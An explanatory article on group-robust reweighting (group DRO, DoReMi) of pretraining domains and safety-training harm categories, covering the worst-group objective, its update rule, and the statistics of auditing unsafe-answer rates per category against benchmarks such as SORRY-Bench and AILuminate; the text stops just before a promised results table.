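# Group-robust reweighting of data domains and harm categories in language model training

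## Training mixtures, groups and the worst-case objective

Group-robust reweighting is a family of methods for deciding how much each part of a language model's training data should count. In pretraining, the long first stage, a language model learns by predicting text from a blend of web pages, books, encyclopaedia articles and code. Later stages use much smaller sets of examples that show the model how to behave, including how to respond to requests for help with something dangerous. Ordinary training lowers the average prediction error over the whole blend. Group-robust methods track the error on each part separately and shift weight towards whichever part the model currently does worst on.

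Group-robust reweighting grew out of research on fairness, and most experiments since then have been on pretraining text. In principle it also applies to safety training, where the groups are categories of harm and a model could behave safely on average but answer badly in a rarer category. Few published experiments have tested this use.

### What a mixture is

A group is a labelled part of the training data. It can be a data domain, meaning text from one kind of source, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. It can also be a harm category, meaning prompts that would lead to one kind of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, if the model answered them unsafely.

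A training mixture gives each group a mixture weight, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. In the formulation that Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, use for pretraining domains, the training distribution is the weighted sum of the groups:

$$P_q = \sum_g q_g P_g$$

Here $P_g$ is the data of group $g$ and $q_g$ is its weight. Each training example is drawn by picking a group with probability $q_g$, then picking an example from that group. The Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text from 22 domains, is a standard example of such a mixture. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) reports that it contains 24% web data, 9% Wikipedia and 4% GitHub, and notes that its default weights are based on rules of thumb.

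A safety data set is also a mixture, made up of harm categories. Some safety data sets pair each harmful prompt with a safe answer for the model to imitate. Others contain preference pairs, each with one prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. Unless the developer sets the weights deliberately, each harm category counts in proportion to its number of examples, which may not reflect how serious the harm is or how badly the model handles it.

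There are two ways to apply the weights. Resampling draws examples in proportion to them, while loss scaling keeps the draws unchanged and multiplies each group's training error by its weight. The two methods move the model in the same direction on average at any single step, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, found that their results differ over a whole pretraining run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven parts general-knowledge text to one part mathematics, then repeated the run with the same text but twice the multiplier on the mathematics error. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, also rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27. Raising the share of mathematics to one part in four, with equal multipliers, did worse on both tests than keeping that share and doubling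 the multiplier. How much of a group the model sees and how strongly each error affects the model are separate settings, and a single mixture weight can refer to either.

### Average loss and the smaller group

The training error in question is the loss. For a piece of text $x$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text:

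$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x)$$

The loss is about 0.1 for a token (a word or word fragment) to which the model gave probability 0.9, and about 4.6 for one to which it gave probability 0.01. In safety training on written answers, $x$ is the safe answer given the harmful prompt. With preference pairs, the loss usually uses the probability that the better answer beats the worse one.

As an invented example, suppose a safety set holds 9,000 fraud prompts and 1,000 self-harm prompts, and training could produce either of two models.

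| | Loss on fraud | Loss on self-harm | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.21 | 1.3 |

Ordinary training favours model A. The average is $0.9 \times L_{\text{fraud}} + 0.1 \times L_{\text{self-harm}}$, so an extra 0.1 of loss on fraud cancels a reduction of 0.9 on self-harm. These weights come from the number of prompts in each category, not from a decision that fraud matters nine times as much.

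Minimizing the average loss can favor a majority by more than its share of the data. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the model is a single number $\theta$ and each user's loss is the distance from $\theta$ to that user's position. If 90% of users are at −1 and 10% are at +1, moving $\theta$ to the right from −1 adds 0.9 per unit to the average loss through the majority and subtracts only 0.1 through the minority. The average is therefore lowest at exactly −1, where $\theta$ would be if the minority were absent. The majority then has a loss of 0 and the minority a loss of 2. At $\theta = 0$ both groups would have a loss of 1, but the average would be 1 instead of 0.2.

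A milder version of this occurs with real text. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained a model on Yelp reviews and measured a perplexity of 32 on other Yelp reviews. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token; lower is better.) When they trained on a mixture of 10% Yelp and 90% newswire, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. In their main experiments they kept the number of Yelp sentences at 500,000 and only added news, so the higher perplexity did not come from a shortage of reviews. Adding a little news helped, but adding more hurt performance on reviews once they made up less than about 40% of the mixture.

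### The worst-group objective

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average with a different target. In the form that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set out, training looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q \in \Delta} \; \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the model's average loss on group $g$ and $\Delta$ is the set of all possible mixture weights. Read it from the inside. Fix a model, and let an opponent choose whichever mixture makes that model look worst. Then, among all models, choose the one that looks best under its own worst mixture.

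The opponent's best move is simple. Let $L_{\max}$ be the largest of the group losses. Since the weights are non-negative and sum to one,

$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \le \sum_g q_g L_{\max} = L_{\max}$$

and the opponent reaches this ceiling by putting weight 1 on the worst group and 0 on the rest. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. For model A in the table, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.10, equal weights give 1.5, and all the weight on self-harm gives 2.0. So the inner maximum is just the loss of the single worst group, and the whole objective is to make that loss as small as possible. Model B wins, 1.3 against 2.0.

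Group size no longer appears in the formula, so a harm category with 50 prompts counts as much as one with 50,000. Severity was never included, so if the model's worst loss is on spam, spam gets the weight, whatever the loss on bomb-making. If self-harm is the worst group, any rise in the fraud loss is acceptable in exchange for the smallest fall in the self-harm loss, provided fraud does not become the new worst group. Hashimoto and colleagues trace this criterion to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just arrangement is one that does best by its worst-off group. They accept that it inherits the standing criticisms of Rawls, including extreme risk aversion.

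Although the opponent puts all the weight on one group at a time, these methods produce mixtures because the worst group changes during training. As training lowers that group's loss, another group becomes the worst and the weight moves there. In practice the weight moves gradually, because the usual algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps. The mixture is the average of these weights over training.

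It is less clear whether that blend is useful without the process that produced it. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), ordinary weighted training on some fixed mixture can arrive at the robust model. Neural network losses are not convex, and Sagawa and colleagues also give a two-example case where the robust solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting ends at a worst loss of 1.0.

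### From nearby distributions to named groups

Group DRO is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, which protects a model against a set of possible test distributions. Someone has to choose that set, and the obvious choice is every distribution close to the training data.

In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues addressed what they named representation disparity, in which a model has low loss overall but high loss for a small group, as when speech recognisers fail on minority accents. They also showed that the disparity can grow with each round of training, because badly served users leave and the next round's data contains even fewer of them. Online services often do not know which group a user belongs to, so the method had to work without group labels. It minimises the worst loss over every distribution within a given distance of the training data. In practice, this means ignoring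 examples whose loss is below some threshold and giving the rest more weight the higher their loss.

Without labels, guaranteeing protection for a group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data requires a distance of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ in their measure, which is 81 for a 10% group and 9,801 for a 1% group. A set that wide covers much more than the group. In their test of a text autocomplete system, the method raised the median satisfaction of users typing tweets in African-American English, the minority dialect, from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. But Hashimoto and colleagues warn that high-loss examples planted by an adversary can look just like a neglected minority.

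In language modelling the problem is worse, because the highest-loss sentences in any corpus are mostly junk. Oren and colleagues tried a method closely related to the unlabelled one, training the model to do well on every sufficiently large subset of sentences. Perplexity on reviews rose above 80, far worse than with ordinary training, because the worst subset could consist entirely of garbled sentences that no real test would contain. Sagawa and colleagues describe the general failure as optimising for "implausible worst-case distributions". Safety data sets also contain junk, such as mangled prompts and mislabelled answers, and a method that gives more weight to the highest-loss examples would presumably give more weight to these.

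To fix this, Oren and colleagues automatically sorted sentences into ten topics and allowed the worst case to change only the proportions of topics, not the mix of sentences within a topic. Combined with a correction for topics that are hard for any model to predict, this lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training on the same mixture of Yelp reviews and news. Junk sentences are still in the data, but they are spread across topics, so they cannot form a group of their own.

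Sagawa and colleagues then took the groups as given and applied the objective to large neural networks, where at first it had almost no effect. On MultiNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on the worst of six groups was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with group DRO. Both models had fitted nearly every training example, so every group's training loss was close to zero, and minimising the maximum loss was little different from minimising the average. When training was stopped early, before the model could memorise the data, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%. Pretraining rarely gets near zero loss, but fine-tuning repeatedly on a few thousand safety examples might, so this caveat probably matters more for harm categories than for data domains.

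DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) used group DRO to choose a data mixture instead of to train a robust model. It ran group DRO over pretraining domains on a small proxy model, averaged the domain weights over training, and discarded the proxy. The averaged weights then set the data mixture for a much larger model. This made the method practical at scale, but the large model never trains on the worst-group objective, so the gap between fixed weights and a robust model applies to it directly.

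### What a practitioner has to settle

The formula leaves four things open, and each of them affects which groups gain protection.

The worst-case objective depends on groups defined in advance. It takes the maximum of the groups' average losses, so the model can do badly on one harm within a larger category without raising the maximum. If prompts about eating disorders make up a twentieth of a self-harm category, the model can fail on all of them while the category's average loss stays low.

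A group's raw loss can be high because the model has trained on too little of its text or because the text is hard to predict however much of it the model sees. When Oren and colleagues left out their correction for this, training went almost entirely to hard material such as long news stories. DoReMi corrects for difficulty by subtracting the loss of a reference model, a separately trained model that serves as a baseline for each group. Li and colleagues instead give high-loss pretraining domains less weight, arguing that their training signal is noisier, and report gains on all five of their benchmarks. They did not measure the worst group's loss, so their results don't refute group DRO, but they do show that high loss alone is weak evidence that a domain needs more weight.

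The outcome of group DRO also depends on how each group's loss is measured. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to imitate three specialist teachers, for mathematics, code and instruction following, and measured each domain's loss as the gap between the small model's predictions and the teacher's. These gaps were on different scales, and when group DRO used the raw gap as the loss, it ended up giving the entire budget to code. Instruction following got almost nothing, although it had slipped furthest from its own best level. The choice of loss matters even more for harm categories, because a model can assign high probability to a written safe answer and still produce an unsafe one when it answers freely.

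The last choices are the update settings, which determine how far the weights move at each step and the minimum weight every group keeps. Xie and colleagues used one pair of values throughout and did not tune them much. Small batches make these settings harder to choose because they add noise. In the run that Chen and colleagues examined, the worst domain changed 52 times in 145 steps, and its lead over the runner-up, excluding spikes, was smaller than the noise more than half the time. Small steps average out more of that noise, but the weights then need more data to settle. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) points out that pretraining usually passes over each example only once, so a large part of the corpus may be used up before they do.

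## Finding which harm categories are poorly protected

A developer has to identify the worst-off harm category before protecting it. The usual method is an audit, in which the developer sends the model test prompts from every category and compares the rates of unsafe answers. Reweighting only makes sense if the categories' true rates differ, and a small audit can easily show a difference by chance when they don't.

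### Auditing each category

The developer starts with a list of harm categories (whose boundaries people dispute) and collects held-out prompts for each, meaning prompts the model has not trained on. The model answers every prompt. A judge, usually another language model, then labels each answer safe or unsafe under a written policy. If category $g$ has $n_g$ test prompts and the judge labels $k_g$ of the answers unsafe, the unsafe rate is

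$$\hat p_g = \frac{k_g}{n_g}$$

This only estimates how the model would behave on all prompts of that kind, so it needs a confidence interval. The simplest textbook interval fails for well-trained models, because a category with no unsafe answers gets an interval of zero width, as if ten safe answers proved that the model never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

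with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. It gives these results:

| Test prompts | Unsafe answers | Unsafe rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 3.8% to 6.5% |

The first row matches the design of *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, using ten prompts in each of 44 categories. All 440 prompts are enough to compare models overall, but a model that refuses all ten prompts in a category might still answer a quarter of such requests. Detecting small gaps between categories takes far more data. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon has a 5.7% chance of a safeguard failing in a single attempt on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons. Distinguishing these two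 rates would take roughly 17,000 independent attempts in each category.

These intervals assume that each prompt is independent evidence, which is often untrue. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark whose 43,090 prompts come from inserting 725 sentence fragments into 32 templates. A model that fails on one version of a fragment will probably fail on others, so the real uncertainty is larger than the prompt count suggests. Sampling several answers to each prompt has the same limitation, because it averages out random variation in the answers but adds no new requests.

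A prompt's style also affects how often models comply. When Xie, Qi and colleagues rephrased their instructions as questions, six of eight models complied slightly less often, in one case by 13 percentage points. If an audit's fraud prompts were instructions and its self-harm prompts were questions, some of the difference in compliance between the two categories would come from the grammar.

The judge can be a bigger source of error than the sample. Vidgen and colleagues used LlamaGuard, a language model trained to flag unsafe content, and had three people check 1,320 of its decisions. Of the 660 answers LlamaGuard flagged as unsafe, a majority of the three agreed on only 358. Of the 660 it passed, they judged 88 unsafe, or about 13%. Since LlamaGuard passed more than 95% of all answers, it may well have missed more unsafe answers than it caught, although the checked sample was not random.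 If a judge misses a larger share of the unsafe answers in one category than in another, that category will look better protected than it is, and adding prompts won't correct the error.

A high compliance rate doesn't always mean weak protection, either. Most of the 56 models that Xie, Qi and colleagues tested gave legal advice when asked. Their benchmark counts this as complying with a potentially unsafe request, but many developers allow it. GPT-4o also answered most requests for advice on adult topics, which earlier GPT models had mostly refused, but OpenAI's published rules permitted such answers by then. Before comparing categories, a developer has to decide what the model should do in each one. Otherwise, reweighting could train the model not to give answers that the developer wants.

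### How uneven protection is

With those cautions, the published evidence suggests that protection is uneven. The 56 models in *SORRY-Bench*, all from 2024 or earlier, complied on average with 9% to 11% of requests in the categories of harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. The average was above 50% in a few other categories, though policy explains some of this, as with legal advice.

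More recently, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation an automated attack needs to defeat a model's safeguards in *Risk Under Pressure*. For each harm category, they recorded the average computation used per prompt by the time the attack had succeeded on half the prompts. For Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a small open model with extra safety training, this figure varied about fivefold across six categories and was lowest for cybercrime and highest for harassment and bullying. On a second benchmark with ten categories, it varied about threefold and was lowest for privacy and highest for expert advice.

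They also compared the model with the version without the extra safety training. Overall, the training cut the attacker's average success per unit of computation by more than a quarter, but that figure rose in two categories, cybercrime and illegal activities. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would have missed these increases.

The exact size of the range is less certain. The first benchmark has 200 prompts, about 33 per category, and the second has 100, about ten per category. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated each attack with ten random seeds but used the same prompts, so a category could still look weak because its few prompts happened to be easy targets. The two benchmarks also share some prompts. A single eight-billion-parameter model judged all the answers, and Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that its judgments may be biased between categories.

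### Is skewed data the cause?

Ehghaghi and colleagues say the unevenness "likely reflects" imbalances in safety training data, citing *SORRY-Bench* for the claim that some harm types receive over three times as much coverage as others. If imbalance is the cause, reweighting could help, because it is designed to stop a category's share of the data from determining how well the model learns it.

However, the citation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Xie, Qi and colleagues counted prompts in safety tests, not training sets. They used GPT-4 to sort the prompts from ten earlier benchmarks into their 44 categories, and found that fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and system intrusion were heavily overrepresented. Self-harm had about a third as many prompts as fraud, and animal-related crimes and violations of personal privacy were also scarce. Developers may well build training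 sets from similar sources with similar gaps, but the count doesn't show what Qwen3-4B-SafeRL was trained on.

Testing can hide a weak category when that category makes up a small share of the prompts. OpenAI's evaluation of its models in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. More than half concerned illicit wrongdoing, a broad category that includes biological risks and cybersecurity. Such a sample is reasonable for estimating what happens in everyday use, but it can obscure changes in smaller categories. If a category makes up 3% of the prompts and its unsafe rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points.

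The same work suggests another reason categories might differ. Yuan and colleagues found that refusal training works well when a request is openly malicious and poorly when it could have a legitimate purpose. Most of these dual-use requests fell under illicit wrongdoing. Someone asking how to break into a computer might be paid to test its security, whereas a request to write abuse about a classmate is much harder to mistake for something innocent. A model could therefore be easier to attack on cybercrime than on harassment, even if it had trained on equal numbers of examples of each.

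Whether reweighting is likely to help depends on which explanation is correct. If a category is weak because its examples count for too little, giving them more weight should help. If it is weak because harmful requests look like legitimate ones, extra weight on the same examples could mostly teach the model to refuse both. An audit can't distinguish between these explanations, but a developer could test them by training two otherwise identical models with different weights on that category, then measuring both unsafe answers and refusals of legitimate requests.

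### Grading a system by its weakest category

MLCommons has tried two ways to combine an audit's rates for each harm category, and the first resembled group DRO. In version 0.5 of its benchmark, Vidgen and colleagues graded a system on each of seven hazard categories and used the lowest grade as the overall grade. They said this was to avoid overstating the system's safety. Averaging over the prompts would have made the result mostly about hate, which had 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts, compared with 1,810 for suicide and self-harm.

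For each category, Vidgen and colleagues tested three open models and graded systems relative to the one with the highest unsafe rate. A system with no more than half this reference model's rate received "moderate-low" risk, one with a similar rate "moderate", one with two to four times the rate "moderate-high", and one with more than four times the rate "high". The best grade, "low" risk, required an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference's rate.

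The reference rates ran from 0.3% for indiscriminate weapons to 3.0% for sex-related crimes. A system with an unsafe rate of 2% in both categories would therefore be graded high risk on weapons, where its rate is nearly seven times the reference, and moderate risk on sex-related crimes, where its rate is two-thirds of the reference. This means a system's worst category by grade may not be its worst by raw rate. Grading against reference models sets a standard that other models have already met, but it also allows a system to fail often in any category where the reference models do badly.

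Five of the 13 systems in that first trial received a high-risk grade overall. Three of those five were high-risk in every category, so the other two each had at least one better grade that did not count under the rule.

The lowest-grade rule is now history. Under the current rules, which *AILuminate* (2025) sets out for version 1.0, MLCommons calculates the overall grade from all the answers pooled together and publishes separate grades for 12 hazard categories beside it. The reference is now a composite of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. For each category, and for the overall score, it takes the higher unsafe rate of the two. The grades run as follows:

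| Grade | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons still lists version 1.0 on its website with both kinds of grade. Each of the twelve categories has 1,000 prompts, so all categories count equally in the pooled rate. This keeps hate from dominating the score, but the pooled rate can still hide one bad category. If a system has an unsafe rate of 0.9% in eleven categories and 6% in the twelfth, and the reference rate is 1% throughout, its pooled rate is about 1.3%, which earns a Good. The twelfth category, at six times the reference rate, is Poor. Under the old rule, the whole system would have received the worst grade.

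The category grades are the useful part for someone deciding where to add training weight, but they need to be read with some care because MLCommons files each unsafe answer under the category of its prompt. If a defamation prompt produces an answer that contains no defamation but helps with some other crime, the failure counts against defamation.

### Weak or just unlucky

Any rule that picks out the category with the worst test result, whether to grade a model or to assign extra training weight, tends to select categories that did badly partly by chance. Suppose a model has a true unsafe rate of 5% in each of 14 categories, and the developer tests each category with 100 independent prompts. Each category should produce five unsafe answers on average, but some will produce more and some fewer.

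For one category, the chance of eight or fewer unsafe answers is about 0.937. For all 14 to stay at eight or below, this has to happen 14 times:

$$P(\text{highest} \le 8) = 0.937^{14} \approx 0.40$$

So there is a 60% chance that at least one category shows a rate of 9% or more. The highest rate averages about 9%, and the lowest is typically about 2%. The developer would see a more than fourfold spread between identical categories.

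A 95% confidence interval is reliable for a category chosen in advance, but it is less reliable here because the developer chose the category for its high result. For nine unsafe answers out of 100, the interval is 4.8% to 16.2%, which just includes the true rate. For ten, it starts at 5.5%, above the true rate, and in about a third of such audits the highest category has ten or more. One remedy is to widen all 14 intervals to about 99.6% confidence, so that the chance of any of them missing the true rate is roughly 5%. The interval for nine unsafe answers then becomes 3.6% to 20.8%. This prevents most false alarms, but such a wide interval gives very little information about how bad the category is.

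The lowest-grade rule has the same weakness. If a system is exactly as safe as a reference model whose unsafe rate is 1% in all 12 categories of version 1.0, each category has about an 8% chance of reaching 15 unsafe answers in 1,000, enough to drop it from Good to Fair. The chance that at least one category does so is about 64%. A system that deserves a Good in every category would therefore usually get a Fair or worse overall, and adding categories would make this more likely.

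A second test set is the better remedy. The developer uses the first set to pick a suspect category, then tests that category again on fresh prompts of the same kind. If the first result was bad luck, there is no reason to expect it again. The table compares an unlucky category, with a true rate of 5%, to a weak one, with a true rate of 12%.

| | Unlucky (true rate 5%) | Weak (true rate 12%) |
|---|---|---|
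| Expected unsafe answers in 100 fresh prompts | 5 | 12 |
| Chance of nine or more in 100 fresh prompts | 6% | 86% |
| Typical 95% interval from 1,000 fresh prompts | 3.8% to 6.5% | 10.1% to 14.2% |

The developer should estimate the rate from the second set alone. Averaging 5% on the second set with an unlucky 9% on the first gives 7%, which is still too high. Retesting the top three or four categories is also safer than retesting only the top one. If one category has a true rate of 12% and the other 13 have 5%, the weak one ranks first without a tie in the first audit only about three times in four. Retesting a few categories with 1,000 prompts each still takes far fewer prompts than running 1,000 in all 14.

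MLCommons already has suitable data for this. According to *AILuminate*, its practice set and official set each contain 12,000 prompts, drawn at random from the same pool. MLCommons keeps the official set secret so that developers can't tune their models to it. A developer could use the practice set to identify categories that seem poorly protected, then check them against the category grades from the official test. With 1,000 prompts per category, chance also affects the measured rates less. If all 12 categories had a true rate of 5%, the highest measured rate would typically be about 6%.

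Testing again with fresh prompts doesn't correct for a biased judge. If the judge wrongly flags harmless answers about medicines, it will do so on both sets of prompts, and the category will look weak both times. MLCommons considers errors by its automated judge the largest source of uncertainty in its scores. Before giving a category more weight, the developer should therefore have people read a sample of its answers, including some that the judge passed.

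The second set is also needed to judge whether reweighting worked. Suppose the developer skips the retest, gives extra weight to the category that scored 9% by bad luck, trains again and measures an unsafe rate of 5% on new prompts. The old model would probably have scored 5% on those prompts too, so the drop from 9% doesn't show that the extra weight helped. A fair comparison tests both models on the same fresh prompts in every category, because the extra weight may have been taken from a category that needed it more.

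## Updating the mixture weights during training

An audit measures harm categories after a training run. Group DRO adjusts the mixture weights at every step of the run, using the model's training loss on each group. It needs no judge and adds little computation. Sagawa and colleagues found that its run time differed from that of ordinary training by less than 5%. But loss does not measure the unsafe rate, so the category that gains weight may not be the one that would be chosen from an audit.

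### The update

In DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues ran on pretraining domains, all $m$ groups start with equal weights. Training then repeats six steps:

1. Draw a batch, giving every group the same chance of supplying each example.
2. Compute the model's average loss per token on each group, $L_g$. (DoReMi first subtracts a reference model's loss.)
3. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of the step size $\eta$ times its loss: $q'_g = q_g e^{\eta L_g}$.
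4. Divide the new weights by their total, so that they sum to one again.
5. Mix in a small uniform share $c$, by multiplying every weight by $1-c$ and adding $c/m$.
6. Update the model to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$, using the new weights.

At the end of the run, DoReMi returns the average of the weights over all the steps.

Steps 3 and 4 are called exponentiated gradient ascent. The gradient is the slope of the weighted loss with respect to each weight, which is just $L_g$. The exponential comes from a compromise between moving weight to high-loss groups and staying close to the old weights. The new weights are the ones that maximise

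$$\eta \sum_g q_g L_g - \sum_g q_g \log \frac{q_g}{q_g^{\text{old}}}$$

subject to summing to one. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the new weights move away from the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\log(q_g/q_g^{\text{old}}) = \eta L_g$ plus a constant shared by all groups, which is the multiplication in step 3 followed by the division in step 4. Without the penalty, all the weight would jump to the worst group at once. The earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues did pick out the worst groups at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

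### Four harm categories

Suppose a safety set has four categories with the losses below, and the step size is 1. The table leaves out the uniform share and keeps the losses constant, as if the model never improved.

| | Self-harm | Weapons | Fraud | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Multiplier, $e^{\text{loss}}$ | 1.221 | 2.460 | 1.492 | 1.350 |
| Starting weight | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
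| After 1 step | 0.187 | 0.377 | 0.229 | 0.207 |
| After 2 steps | 0.129 | 0.522 | 0.192 | 0.157 |
| After 10 steps | 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

Fraud has twice the loss of self-harm, but its weight still falls from the first update. Every multiplier is above one, so after the division in step 4, a category's weight rises only if its multiplier is above the weighted average. The second-worst category can therefore lose weight when the worst has a much higher loss. Adding the same amount to all four losses would not change the weights, because the division cancels its effect.

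A smaller step size slows this down. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on weapons reaches only 0.261 after one step and takes ten steps to reach the value the table shows after one. With a step size of 10, weapons would hold 99% of the weight after one step. The right step size depends on the scale of the losses. Measuring loss in bits instead of natural-logarithm units makes every loss 1.44 times larger, which has the same effect as raising the step size by that factor. The step size of 1 that Xie and colleagues used is therefore specific to their kind of loss, and a developer who measures something else would have to tune it again.

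The weights also lag behind changes in the losses. Without a uniform share, a group's weight depends on its total loss over all the steps so far, not just its latest loss. Suppose the weapons loss is 0.9 for two steps and then falls to 0.3, while the fraud loss stays at 0.4. Fraud is now the worst category, but the total loss for weapons is still 1.0 higher, and that gap shrinks by only 0.1 per step. Weapons therefore keeps the larger weight for nearly ten more steps. A smaller step size doesn't shorten this delay, but it reduces the difference between the weights. At the start of the delay, weapons has 2.7 times the weight of fraud with a step size of 1, and only 1.1 times with a step size of 0.1.

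The uniform share limits how long past losses affect the weights. Suppose the original losses last for 100 steps, and then the losses for self-harm and weapons swap. Without a uniform share, self-harm's weight would take another 100 steps to match that of weapons. With the value of 0.001 that Xie and colleagues used, no category's weight can fall below 0.00025, and self-harm's weight overtakes that of weapons in 11 steps. This protects categories that the model handles well at first but could get worse at while training focuses on others.

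A weight of 0.00025 contributes almost no training signal. A developer who wants every category to keep a meaningful influence needs to distribute a larger share of the weight uniformly. Setting that share to 0.2 would guarantee each of the four categories at least 5% of the weight and cap the worst category at 85%. The worst category would then improve more slowly, but this is worthwhile if the others would otherwise get worse.

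### A game with a guarantee

The algorithm is a two-player game. At each step, one player shifts a little weight to groups where the model's loss is high, which raises the weighted loss, and the other makes a small update to the model to lower it. If they reach a point where neither player can gain by moving alone, the model has the lowest possible worst-group loss.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that this works when the losses are convex. Their proof also assumes that the losses, their slopes and the size of the model's parameters all have upper limits. It covers a version of the algorithm that draws one example from one random group per step. After $T$ steps, take the average of the model's parameters over the run. The expected gap between that model's worst-group loss and the best achievable one is at most

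$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{40\,(R^2 S^2 + H^2 \log m)}$$

where $R$, $S$ and $H$ are the limits on the parameters, the slopes and the losses. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. Doubling the number of groups takes slightly more than four times as many steps to keep the same bound. If all three limits equal 1, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes about 153,000 steps with four groups and about 37 million with 44, the number of categories in *SORRY-Bench*. These are worst-case figures and real runs may need far fewer steps, but they do show that the guarantee gets much weaker as the categories get finer.

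The proof does not cover language models because their losses are not convex, and without convexity a point where neither player can gain may not exist. The proof also assumes that the loss is bounded, but logarithmic loss has no upper limit. Finally, the guarantee is for a model whose parameters are averaged over the whole run. In the convex case, that model's loss is no higher than the average loss of the models it combines, but averaging a neural network's parameters this way can produce a model worse than any of them. Sagawa and colleagues report that the algorithm still behaved well on their networks, but their evidence comes from only three data sets.

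### Why the weights are averaged

The game can cycle even when the losses are convex. In the earlier example of a one-number model, a majority of users are at −1, a minority are at +1, and each user's loss is their distance from the model. If the model starts at −1 with equal weights, the minority has a loss of 2, so its weight rises and the model moves right. At 0 the two losses are equal, but the minority still has the extra weight from earlier steps, so the model continues towards +1. The majority then has the higher loss, so its weight rises and the model turns back.

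With very small steps this swinging hardly fades, and the final weights depend on where in the cycle training stopped. The average position and weights are much more informative because they match the worst-group solution, with the model at 0 and each weight at one half.

In the four-category example, averaging the weights after the first two steps gives 0.158 for self-harm, 0.450 for weapons, 0.210 for fraud and 0.182 for hate. DoReMi averages the weights over the whole run. But a new model trained on the average weights may not reach the robust solution, even with convex losses. In the one-number example, equal weights make the weighted loss the same everywhere between −1 and +1, so training could stop at −1 and leave the minority with a loss of 2.

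The average also depends on the length of the run. Xie and colleagues found that some domains started with very high weights that fell quickly, and the weights became fairly stable after about 50,000 of 200,000 steps. Suppose a group has a weight of 0.4 for the first 10,000 steps and 0.02 after that. Its average is 0.21 over a run of 20,000 steps but only 0.04 over 200,000. Safety training is usually much shorter than pretraining, so the early swings could make up most of the average. A developer could leave out the first part of the run, but this would lose information about which categories need the most help early on.

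### Loss scaling or resampling

Once the algorithm has produced a weight, the developer has to apply it. A group's pull on the model is the probability of drawing it, $p_g$, times the multiplier on its loss, $w_g$:

$$q_g = p_g w_g$$

Resampling applies the group weights entirely through the sampling probabilities $p_g$, while the loss scaling in step 6 samples all groups equally and applies the weights through the loss multipliers $w_g$. Both methods give the same average gradient at a given step, but the amount it varies from batch to batch differs.

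DoReMi's run with a 1-billion-parameter proxy model shows how much noisier updates can be under loss scaling than under resampling. OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, ended with an average weight of 33%. Under loss scaling it supplied only one in 22 examples, or about 23 in a batch of 512, and those 23 received a third of the total weight in the update. Resampling at the same weight would have drawn about 168. If every domain's gradients were equally noisy, loss scaling with the final average weights would give updates about 3.6 times the variance of resampling, equivalent to resampling with a batch of only 141 examples.

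This may explain a result Xie and colleagues found when they compared models of equal size. They trained the proxy with loss scaling and the main model on text resampled with the proxy's average weights. The baseline used The Pile's default weights. The table shows losses averaged over The Pile's 22 domains, and lower is better.

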